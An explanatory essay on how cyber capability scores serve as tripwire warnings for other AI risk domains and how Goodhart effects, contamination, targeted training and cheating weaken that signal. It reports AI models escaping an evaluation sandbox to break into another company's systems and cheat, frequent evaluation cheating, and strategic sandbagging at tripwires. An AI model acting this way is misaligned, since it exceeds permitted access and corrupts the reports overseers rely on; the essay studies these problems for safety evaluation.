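# Goodhart effects when one AI risk domain is watched as a warning for others

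## Why one risk domain is watched, and what Goodhart's law says about it

People who study the dangers of advanced AI usually sort them into domains. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses four: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and manipulation, and autonomy, meaning ways a model could gather resources with no person in the loop. Models advance at different rates in these domains, and some domains are far easier to measure than others. Some people who track AI risk therefore follow one domain closely, called the watched domain, and treat progress in it as an early sign of danger in the rest. The usual choice is cyber, which covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, often together with the related skill of coding.

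Readings from a watched domain matter most when a decision depends on them. A tripwire is a capability level, fixed in advance, that should trigger a safeguard or a decision when a model reaches it. Karnofsky makes tripwires part of "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and must delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help from it. These protections can be expensive and slow to build, so a high reading can mean added expense and delay for the developer.

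### Why one area stands in for many

Developers watch one risk domain partly because the most informative tests are hard to run. Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest evaluation that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. This test would come closest to settling whether a model has crossed a tripwire. For biological weapons, it might have a model guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers instead use tests that are easier to run and that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval. A model that fails one of these tests would very probably fail the limit eval too, but passing one is only weak evidence that it would pass the limit eval.

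Other dangers are almost impossible to test directly. Nobody can release a pathogen to find out whether a model's advice was good. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer Carter Musheno wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the general point that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises.

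So people watch one domain in place of several. Karnofsky left several candidate tripwires off his list because another one looked like a good proxy or early warning for them. For instance, an AI that could carry out research on its own might be dangerous in many fields, but the list includes only research on AI itself, which in effect makes AI research the watched domain.

Cyber is a suitable domain to watch because a computer can grade the tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common format, the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string, which a program then checks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes methods ranging from automatically graded tasks like these to studies with human participants, such as randomised trials of emotional dependence on AI. Biology testing falls between the two. The Institute had AI graders score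 written laboratory instructions out of ten, then tried out a selection in a real laboratory.

Even with good instructions, a novice may not be able to complete an experiment. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed the multistage work. Someone watching only the protocol test would have overestimated how much those models helped novices in the laboratory.

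CSIS gives two reasons why cyber danger arrives sooner than danger in other domains. Cyber operations take place entirely on computers, which also makes them convenient to watch, and AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check, especially coding. But if cyber leads partly because of this training, it may be a poor guide to domains that lack it.

### What the watchers look at

Every member firm of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has also published a safety framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most thresholds in these frameworks describe either a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a system that can run an attack from beginning to end without human help. Meta's version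 of the second, for example, is the automated takeover of a company-sized network whose defenders have followed best practice.

Most of these are capability thresholds, which the Forum acknowledges are a compromise. The computing power used to build a model is easy to measure but a weak guide to danger. The likelihood and severity of harm matter most, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Capability lies between the two. So even within cyber, a test score is a proxy for a capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Using cyber to judge biology adds another proxy.

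The best-known recent measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The Institute defines the length of each task in its test suite as the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the suite, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The Institute then fits an exponential curve to the task lengths of the most capable models at each date.

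In November 2025 this method gave a doubling time of eight months, which multiplies task length by almost three in a year. By February 2026 the estimate, counting from late 2024, was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by almost six. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, and the Institute could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. On software tasks, figures from the research non-profit METR imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

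This impressive curve is a fair reason to worry about cyberattacks. It is also a reason to worry about pathogens if the two risks are linked, but Goodhart's law describes how such links fail.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when Goodhart's law took shape. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank had asked for a study of how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, and the Bank used this to argue for lifting direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred. In Goodhart's view, this happened because banks that were newly free to compete had offered much better interest on deposits, and the growth in deposits increased the broad measure. The relationship held up for a narrower measure.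 Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had picked as its indicator.

This led to what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia. In its usual form, it states that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." by people trying to control something. The shorter wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

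Goodhart's older wording fits a watched domain more exactly than Strathern's, though the two are often treated as the same. Strathern's sentence is about a measure ceasing to be good, while Goodhart's is about a regularity, a relationship between two things. Here, the regularity is that cyber scores and dangers in other domains have tended to rise together. That relationship can collapse even if the cyber score remains a good measure of cyber skill.

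### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it. Here, the regulator is whoever monitors the risk, the proxy is the cyber score, and the goal is an accurate picture of danger, often in another domain.

The regressional variant can arise from noise alone. If a score is ability plus luck, selecting the highest scores selects for luck as well as ability. The Institute's curve passes through the best models of each date, so every point on it probably overstates its model's ability a little. The slope is less affected, provided the overstatement is about the same size each time.

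The correction is simple when ability and luck are independent and follow bell curves. A model's expected lead in ability is its lead over the average score multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. If that share is 80%, a ten-point lead in score implies an expected eight-point lead in ability. The correction is larger across domains, because any part of cyber skill that does not carry over to biology also counts as noise. If only half the variation in cyber scores comes from general capability, the shared component that makes scores on different tests rise and fall together, the same ten-point lead implies an expected lead of only five points in general capability. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of proxy avoids this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four to beat. Both are right, because the gap is always there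 but someone who knows the size of the noise can allow for it.

Extremal failures are harder to foresee, as *Embedded Agency* also notes, because the relationship changes sharply outside the range in which anyone has observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The Institute's cyber suite is nearing the limit of what it can measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Under the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. This is saturation, which means that top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Without the cap, success rates are so high that the Institute cannot calculate a task length. Extending the curve past 12 hours is guesswork, because the suite contains no longer tasks.

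In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention makes the measure a worse predictor. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who take two tests whose results are correlated, partly because some students are good at taking tests. A teacher then drills everyone in test-taking. Scores may well improve, but one test now predicts the other less well, because the teacher has changed something that linked them. A developer that polices its own tripwires is in much the same position, because it both sets the cyber threshold and decides what the model trains on. If it trains the model heavily on code, cyber scores rise for a reason that doesn't apply to biology, and the old ratio between the two scores no longer holds.

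The adversarial variant involves another party with goals of its own. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a way out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A score reached that way is worthless as a score. (The break-in, on the other hand, was excellent evidence of cyber skill, probably better than anything the test could have produced.)

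Adversarial Goodhart can occur without hostility. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the incentives a regulator sets create the problem. In one story, which may be a legend, a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed them. A developer who tunes a model to an outside body's test because customers like high scores fits the pattern well enough.

### Which way the reading moves

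In practice, three things weaken the signal from a watched domain, and they do not all push the same way.

Test targeting means choosing data, training or model versions to raise the score on a particular test. Score inflation is the part of the resulting gain that doesn't appear on an unseen test of the same ability. It is not evidence of danger in any domain, including cyber.

Training emphasis is the share of data, compute and effort that a developer gives to one domain. While code gets a large share, this emphasis also raises the cyber reading early. The ability is real, so a watcher is right to fear cyberattacks and is wrong only to assume that the other domains have advanced as far. If developers shift their effort from code to biology, the watcher could make the opposite error, because cyber ability may level off just as biological risk rises.

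Strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, occurs when a model scores below its ability in a way that serves some end. A well-known tripwire is an obvious place to look for it, because a high score there has consequences.

These effects can also occur together. If a model has trained on a test but holds back when taking it, the two effects may offset each other and keep its scores steady, which could be mistaken for a sign that the risk isn't changing. Steady scores therefore need as much scrutiny as a jump.

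The watcher first states what the watched domain is supposed to predict, because no result can count for or against an unstated prediction. If the score has risen, the watcher checks whether the ability rose with it, and then whether heavy training on code made the domain advance early. If the score is low or flat, the watcher first rules out ordinary causes, such as saturation or weak elicitation (the prompts, tools, computing power and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do). Only then is it worth asking whether the model is holding back, which is much harder to establish. The watcher uses the answers to make a single judgment about the other risks and to design a watch whose signal lasts longer.

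## Stating what the watched domain is supposed to predict

Suppose the best cyber score climbs steeply over six months. People tend to draw two conclusions, often together. The first, the direct claim, is that cyberattacks have become more dangerous. The second, the cross-domain claim, is that danger in other domains, such as biological weapons, is near.

The direct claim holds if the test measures cyber skill, but the cross-domain claim holds only if whatever raised that skill has also raised other dangerous skills, or soon will. A watcher who writes "cyber is up, so worry" has not said which claim they mean, and the same event can support one while undermining the other. Suppose a developer builds thousands of practice networks and trains a model to break into them, and the model gets better at breaking into networks, including ones it has never seen. The direct claim holds because an attacker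 using this model can now do more damage to a real company. But the practice networks contained no virology, so the higher score is a poor reason to think the model knows more virology.

### Real skill can still mislead

People associate Goodhart's law with cheating, and this training involved none. A reader might therefore object that if the model can really do what its score suggests, the training has not made the score a worse signal.

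The objection is correct about the direct claim but doesn't affect the cross-domain claim. Doctors sometimes use grip strength as a rough sign of an older patient's general health. If a patient squeezes a hand gripper every evening, their grip really does get stronger and the measurement is still accurate, but the doctor can infer less from it about the patient's heart or general health.

A better version of the objection is that cyber training also helps in other domains. Breaking into a network takes planning, persistence with tools and recovery from mistakes, and a model that learns these skills might also use them in a biology laboratory's software. The cross-domain claim would still hold if these skills transfer well enough, which is an empirical question.

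### Why one domain might be informative about others

The best reason to expect any carry-over between domains is that models which do well on one kind of test tend to do well on other kinds. The standard figures come from *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results. Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated rank correlations, which compare the order in which two tests place the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (A methods note on Epoch AI's data page swaps these two numbers by mistake.) So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

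These figures have weaknesses, which Epoch AI acknowledges. A pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to qualify, and scores on five models can easily correlate by chance. The models also weren't a random sample. The wide range of release dates is a bigger problem. METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Such a wide range produces a high correlation even between tests that disagree about current models, which are usually the ones a watcher is asking about.

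Models' scores on different benchmarks remain correlated after the effect of time is removed, though less strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) subtracted from each score the value predicted by a linear trend in release date. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that scored above trend on one benchmark still tended to score above trend on the others.

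Model size is another common cause of correlated abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. If two abilities are correlated because both increase with size, then improving cyber skill without a bigger model gives no reason to expect the other ability to improve.

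Scores on a cyber quiz and a biology quiz may correlate partly because the two tests share a format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Most capability benchmarks correlated as strongly with benchmarks of a supposedly different ability as with benchmarks of the same ability, which fits Epoch AI's result. But in a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, or free answers graded by another model) predicted a high correlation better than a shared subject did.

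The largest gap in this evidence is that it covers mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are not risk domains, although coding is close to one. The correlations alone cannot justify extrapolating from "good coders are good at mathematics" to "good hackers will soon be good at making pathogens".

### Deep and contingent explanations

How far one can extrapolate depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, examines this with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later component is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

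The first component in Epoch AI's data explained about half of the variance. Every benchmark had a positive and fairly similar weight in it, so it looks like general capability. The second component was much smaller and only "borderline significant". Models scored higher on it if they did well on tests of operating a computer or doing office work, and lower if they did well on vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's immediately recognised this pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components were about as large as random data would produce.

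The first component has a larger share in other data sets. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Zhu found 79% on twelve benchmarks in July 2026. All of these analyses found one dominant component, but its share depends heavily on which models and tests are included, so the differences in share mean little.

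Burnham offers two explanations for why scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

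AI has at times looked like each of these worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. Later, language models trained on ordinary web text beat specialised systems at one language task after another, which fits a deep world.

In a deep world, where the domains depend on a shared ability, a rise in cyber skill is good evidence that this ability has risen, and dangers in other domains should rise too unless something specific holds them back. In a contingent world, cyber and biology scores have risen together because developers paid for both, and the pattern lasts only as long as the spending does. Many customers will pay for a model that writes good code, but few are asking for one that can grow a pathogen, so spending on the two may diverge.

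Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Burnham treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks may point the same way, since much of it would be unnecessary in a deep world. But training on those tasks could also greatly improve other abilities. A cleaner test would check whether an unusual ability that no developer has trained for rises with the rest. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they cannot tell which abilities count as unusual.

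Krakauer also compared models released between March 2023 and March 2024 with models released in the following six months. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, which Krakauer attributes to developers beginning to specialise. A contingent world would produce such a drop as soon as budgets diverged. However, each group contained only seven models, and Krakauer could not establish in either group that a second component was more than chance.

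Zhu had more data, with scores on all twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, but the answer was still unclear. Adjusting for release date reduced the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval for that change ran from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Zhu also tried to predict a model's scores on benchmarks of paid professional and agent work from its other results. A single average explained 77% of the variance in those scores and three factors explained 81%, but the single average did better under a different family of statistical methods. One number therefore accounts for most of the variation in scores, but it probably misses something. Epoch AI describes the assumption behind its own one-number capability index as over-simplified.

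A single ability score could miss differences that matter a good deal to someone watching cyber. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published in 2026, fits four abilities to each model instead of one and predicts missing scores better as a result. Tests of weapons-relevant chemical and biological knowledge help define one axis, and a demanding coding benchmark helps define another. A split between these abilities would make cyber a less reliable warning for chemical and biological risks, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the fit settled on a single set of axes only after its builders added assumptions about how groups of people rank and how successive models improve. Capability indexes built for one domain at a time would show a split more directly.

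### How training emphasis weakens the prediction

The disagreement between deep and contingent explanations is easier to handle with a small model. Let W be a model's score in the watched domain, here cyber, and let R be its ability in some other risk domain. Then

W = G + E + noise

R = G + its own causes

G is general capability, and E is the real cyber skill that comes from training emphasis and does not carry over to other domains. Noise covers luck and measurement error. R's own causes might include how much biology the developer put into training. For now, we assume these terms are all independent of one another.

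*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) splits scores in this way. It compares several structures for the scores of more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks, and prefers one in which each result combines a general factor, a factor specific to the benchmark and noise. The results include a clear case of E rising alone. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, such as a word limit. Models tuned to follow instructions were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, but slightly lower, by 0.22, on the general factor. They were better at following such instructions, but their IFEval scores would have been a misleading sign of general progress.

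Now suppose a watcher uses W to predict R with the best-fitting straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of W and R divided by the variance of W. Only G appears in both equations, so the covariance is simply the variance of G:

slope = var(G) / (var(G) + var(E) + var(noise))

The variance of E is large when developers differ widely in how much they train on cyber. It appears only in the denominator of the slope, so increasing it always flattens the line. In an invented example where var(G) is 1 and var(noise) is 0.25, the slope is 1/1.5, or 0.67, if var(E) is 0.25. If var(E) grows to 2, the slope falls to 1/3.25, or 0.31. A model that leads another by three points on the cyber test would then have an expected lead of only 0.9 points in the other domain, down from 2.

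We can use the same model to answer the objection about real skill. Cyber ability is G + E, without the noise, and the slope for predicting it from W is (var(G) + var(E)) divided by the same total, so the slope rises as var(E) grows.

| Variance of E | Cyber ability predicted by a 3-point lead | Other risk predicted by a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

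Heavy cyber training has made the score a slightly better guide to cyber skill but a much worse guide to other risk domains. Anyone who doesn't separate these two uses of the score will misjudge the other domains, and no improvement to the cyber test can fix that error.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that E does not carry over. If half of it does, so that R = G + E/2 + R's own causes, the same invented numbers give a slope that starts at 0.75 and falls only to 0.62. If all of E carries over, the slope does not fall at all. Someone who accepts the deep explanation should expect nearly full carry-over and can keep trusting the cyber score, while someone who accepts the contingent explanation should expect very little. The evidence does not settle which is right, so it would be reckless to rely on a single figure for carry-over.

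*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a similar problem in economics, in which a bank or a search engine sees an action that reflects both people's natural behaviour and how much they have gamed the system. The more the decision depends on the data, the more people game it, and the less the data reveal about natural behaviour. In one illustration, a slope of 1 falls to 0.7 once people respond. Gaming in that model is worthless in itself, whereas E is real skill, but this difference doesn't matter for predicting R, because anything that raises W without raising R flattens the line. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) adds that higher stakes make an action reveal more about people's ability to game and less about their natural behaviour. By the same logic, as the commercial rewards for coding grow, coding scores should reveal more about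 who invested in coding and less about general capability.

The slope describes differences between models, but watchers mostly follow a single trend over time. If every developer adds three points of E in the same year, all the cyber scores rise by three points, while the spread between models and the slope stay the same. A watcher who applies the old slope of 0.67 to that rise will report a two-point increase in the other risk, even though that risk has not increased.

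The problem is worst among the top-ranked models, which are the ones watchers look at. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor alone, the overall order changed only moderately, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model in the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 1%. This is the regressional effect again, except that the highest scores reflect specific skill as well as luck.

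### Naming the other risk

So far R has been a single quantity, but "danger elsewhere" covers several, and they can behave differently, as tests of persuasion show. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. They then compared scores on the eight tests that gave reliable results with a measure of general capability, and found correlations from 0.90 down to −0.57. Scores on tests of honest argument mostly rose with capability. Of the three manipulation tests, one had scores that rose with capability, one had scores unrelated to it, and one had scores that fell as capability rose.

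The negative result came from a test in which models had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. More capable models declined more often, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as a failure to persuade. Some models declined without openly refusing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was told to defend the false claim but corrected it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

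A cyber score might therefore be a decent guide to how well models could manipulate people but be no use for predicting how much they do. Both are worth predicting, since what a model will do when asked matters for its ordinary users, and its underlying ability matters if someone steals it or finds a way around its refusals. In the slope model, willingness is one of R's own causes, but it isn't independent of general capability because it tends to fall as capability rises.

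A usable prediction has to be narrower than "danger elsewhere is near". It should name one other domain and an ability within it, and give a size, a deadline and a cause. An example, again with invented figures, is "If the length of the longest cyber task that models can reliably complete doubles, then the best score on an unseen virology troubleshooting test, with refusals switched off, will rise by ten points within six months, because general capability has risen." A watcher can check the cause separately, since a rise in general capability should also raise scores on tests that have nothing to do with cyber or biology. If the virology score stays flat for six months after cyber task length doubles, the prediction has failed, even if the cyber test measured cyber skill perfectly.

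## Checking whether a score rose without the ability

A model's cyber score can rise in several ways while its ability stays the same. Test items may leak into the training data, or the developer may choose training data that resemble the test. The developer may train many versions of the model and report the best result. The model may also cheat during the test. Watchers can detect much of this inflation by comparing the score with one from a fresh test, but only if they know what else could make the two scores differ.

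### Test items that leak into training

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. The best-documented recent case is a coding test, SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its tripwires, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions.

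In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many tasks were broken. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a detail the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features the task never requested. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the set, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months.

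OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from the project's release notes about that parameter.

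These two faults make each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a broken task that it would probably fail if it worked from the description alone. Near the top of the scale, extra points therefore came increasingly from exposure to the test. OpenAI's audit is a good reason to distrust further gains on this test, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the exposure added.

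OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor and later withdrew that advice too. Scores on its public portion had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, only 70% are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken tasks. Some of those points are probably undeserved, because one common flaw was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

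Contamination matters more for a tripwire than for a ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds that contamination among widely used public models is mostly uniform. Earlier work had estimated the inflation at several to twenty points. If every model gains about the same amount, the order stays the same, and customers can still use it to choose between models. But if contamination adds ten points to every score, a model that would otherwise score 52% will set off a tripwire at 60%. The paper's audit detects only differences between models, so it cannot show how far all the scores have risen together.

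### Training data that resemble the test

A developer can also raise a score without leaking a single test item. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, deliberately chose training text for its likeness to particular tests. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking, has several steps:

1. The researchers take example questions from the tests and a sample of ten million web documents. An embedding model converts each question and document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together.
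2. Each question ranks all the documents by closeness. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it, so a document that closely matches one question does well even if it has nothing to do with the others.
3. A simple classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of the sample. The researchers run it over the whole collection and keep the highest-scoring 10% of the text for training.

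The researchers trained over 500 models, using amounts of computing power that ranged a thousandfold, and compared their method with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter. When they targeted ten standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language, models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much computing power to match their models' scores, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. Scores improved on nine of the ten tests.

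These gains came from the models getting better at answering new questions of the same kinds, not from memorised answers. The researchers targeted only the practice questions that come with each test, and removed documents that overlapped with the real questions from one of their two text collections. As a check, they also targeted the real questions, which gave an average score of 62.4, compared with 62.3 when they targeted only the practice questions.

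Other abilities suffered, though. In a larger training run, models targeted at the ten standard tests averaged 66.5 on them, against 64.8 for the baseline. On 39 other tests, the same models averaged 44.2, against 46.3 for the baseline and 46.4 for models targeted at those 39 tests. The study calls this an example of Goodhart's law, because the ten tests stopped being a good proxy for general capability once training targeted them directly.

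The 46.4 is a poor comparison because those models had trained towards the tests. The baseline is a fairer one, but it may also have had some advantage, because its designers chose its ingredients partly by trying them against benchmarks, and the 39 tests come from their own collection. The true loss from narrow targeting may therefore be slightly less than the 2.1-point gap between the baseline and the targeted models.

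Training towards a single test had much larger side effects. Models trained towards WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, did very well on it but scored only 27.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. Models trained towards MMLU scored 53% on it.

The study also found a limit to the problem. Models targeted at the 39 diverse tests averaged 65.0 on the ten standard tests, which they had not targeted, about the same as the baseline. Going from one target test to five made little difference to performance on tests outside the set, but adding more after that reliably improved it. Variety seems to have been important, since selecting text that resembled code from GitHub gave an average of 52.3 on the ten standard tests, below the 56.0 for no selection.

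A watcher should therefore ask how many tests a developer aimed at and how much those tests differed. Aiming at three similar capture-the-flag tests is close to the narrow case, while aiming at dozens of varied tasks may well improve general ability. The Apple models were small by current standards, and the study found that larger models do better with looser filtering. Developers may therefore have less reason to select web text narrowly for their largest models, although they can still target tests in later stages of training.

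### Reporting the best of many versions

Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next. To measure this, the Apple researchers trained ten models on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. Reporting only the highest of the ten scores would cause a regressional Goodhart effect.

In an invented example, a developer trains ten versions of a model with equal ability and reports the best score. If chance spreads the scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about three points too high. With a hundred versions, it will be about five points too high. Even without bad intent, a developer that compares many training recipes and keeps whichever scores best on a favourite test will get some of this inflation along with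 some real improvement.

### Cheating during the test

A model can also gain points by breaking the rules of the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this in its own cyber tests in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model takes a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Examples include searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that are not part of the task.

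AISI gave five models 475 runs each, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder reports these rates:

| Model | Runs with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Together they come to about 11% of 2,375 runs. An AI monitor read the record of each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it misses. AISI warns that it may still overlook some, so the true rates are probably higher. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

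These figures include failed attempts to cheat, so subtracting 11% from AISI's published scores would be a mistake. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind every capability result they publish, and to the best of their knowledge, none of those results came from cheating. The rates are more worrying for tests whose organisers don't read transcripts. Asking the model afterwards is a weak substitute for reading them, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

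In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how cheating affects scores. They gave 22 models internet access and ran them on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, without telling them not to cheat. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks and cheated on eight of them.

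Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but that probably overstates the inflation. A model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out, and their further tests suggest that this was often true. Without being told to solve the tasks legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19, but only eight of them without cheating. With that instruction, it passed 20, all without cheating. Under the strictest instruction, the 22 models together solved about 34% of tasks without cheating, up from 26.1% originally. By that measure, cheating had inflated the original average by about seven points, which is still a serious error but about half the first estimate.

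For the strongest models, the result can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The same runs gave an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The first two estimates differ by more than four doublings, which is over a year and a half of progress at METR's doubling time of 4.2 months.

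METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on GPT-5.6 Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Someone watching only the highest figure would have raised a false alarm about software ability, though the cheating itself was a reason for concern.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, in the Hugging Face break-in, the agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluation seem to have been mainly interested in how the scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers. Many of them had tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible to solve. Passing an impossible task is evidence of cheating, so evaluators could plant a few in a test to help detect it, provided the surrounding systems are secure.

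### Comparing the gain with a fresh test

The most direct check for score inflation is to give the same models a private test of the same skill that neither they nor their developers have seen. The watcher runs an older and a newer model on both tests, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget, and compares the gains:

score inflation = gain on the known test − gain on the fresh test

Suppose the older model scores 40% on a well-known cyber test and the newer one scores 70%. On a fresh test, they score 35% and 47%. The gain is 30 points on the known test but only 12 on the fresh one, so 18 points appear to be inflation. The watcher should then base any prediction about other risks on the 12-point gain.

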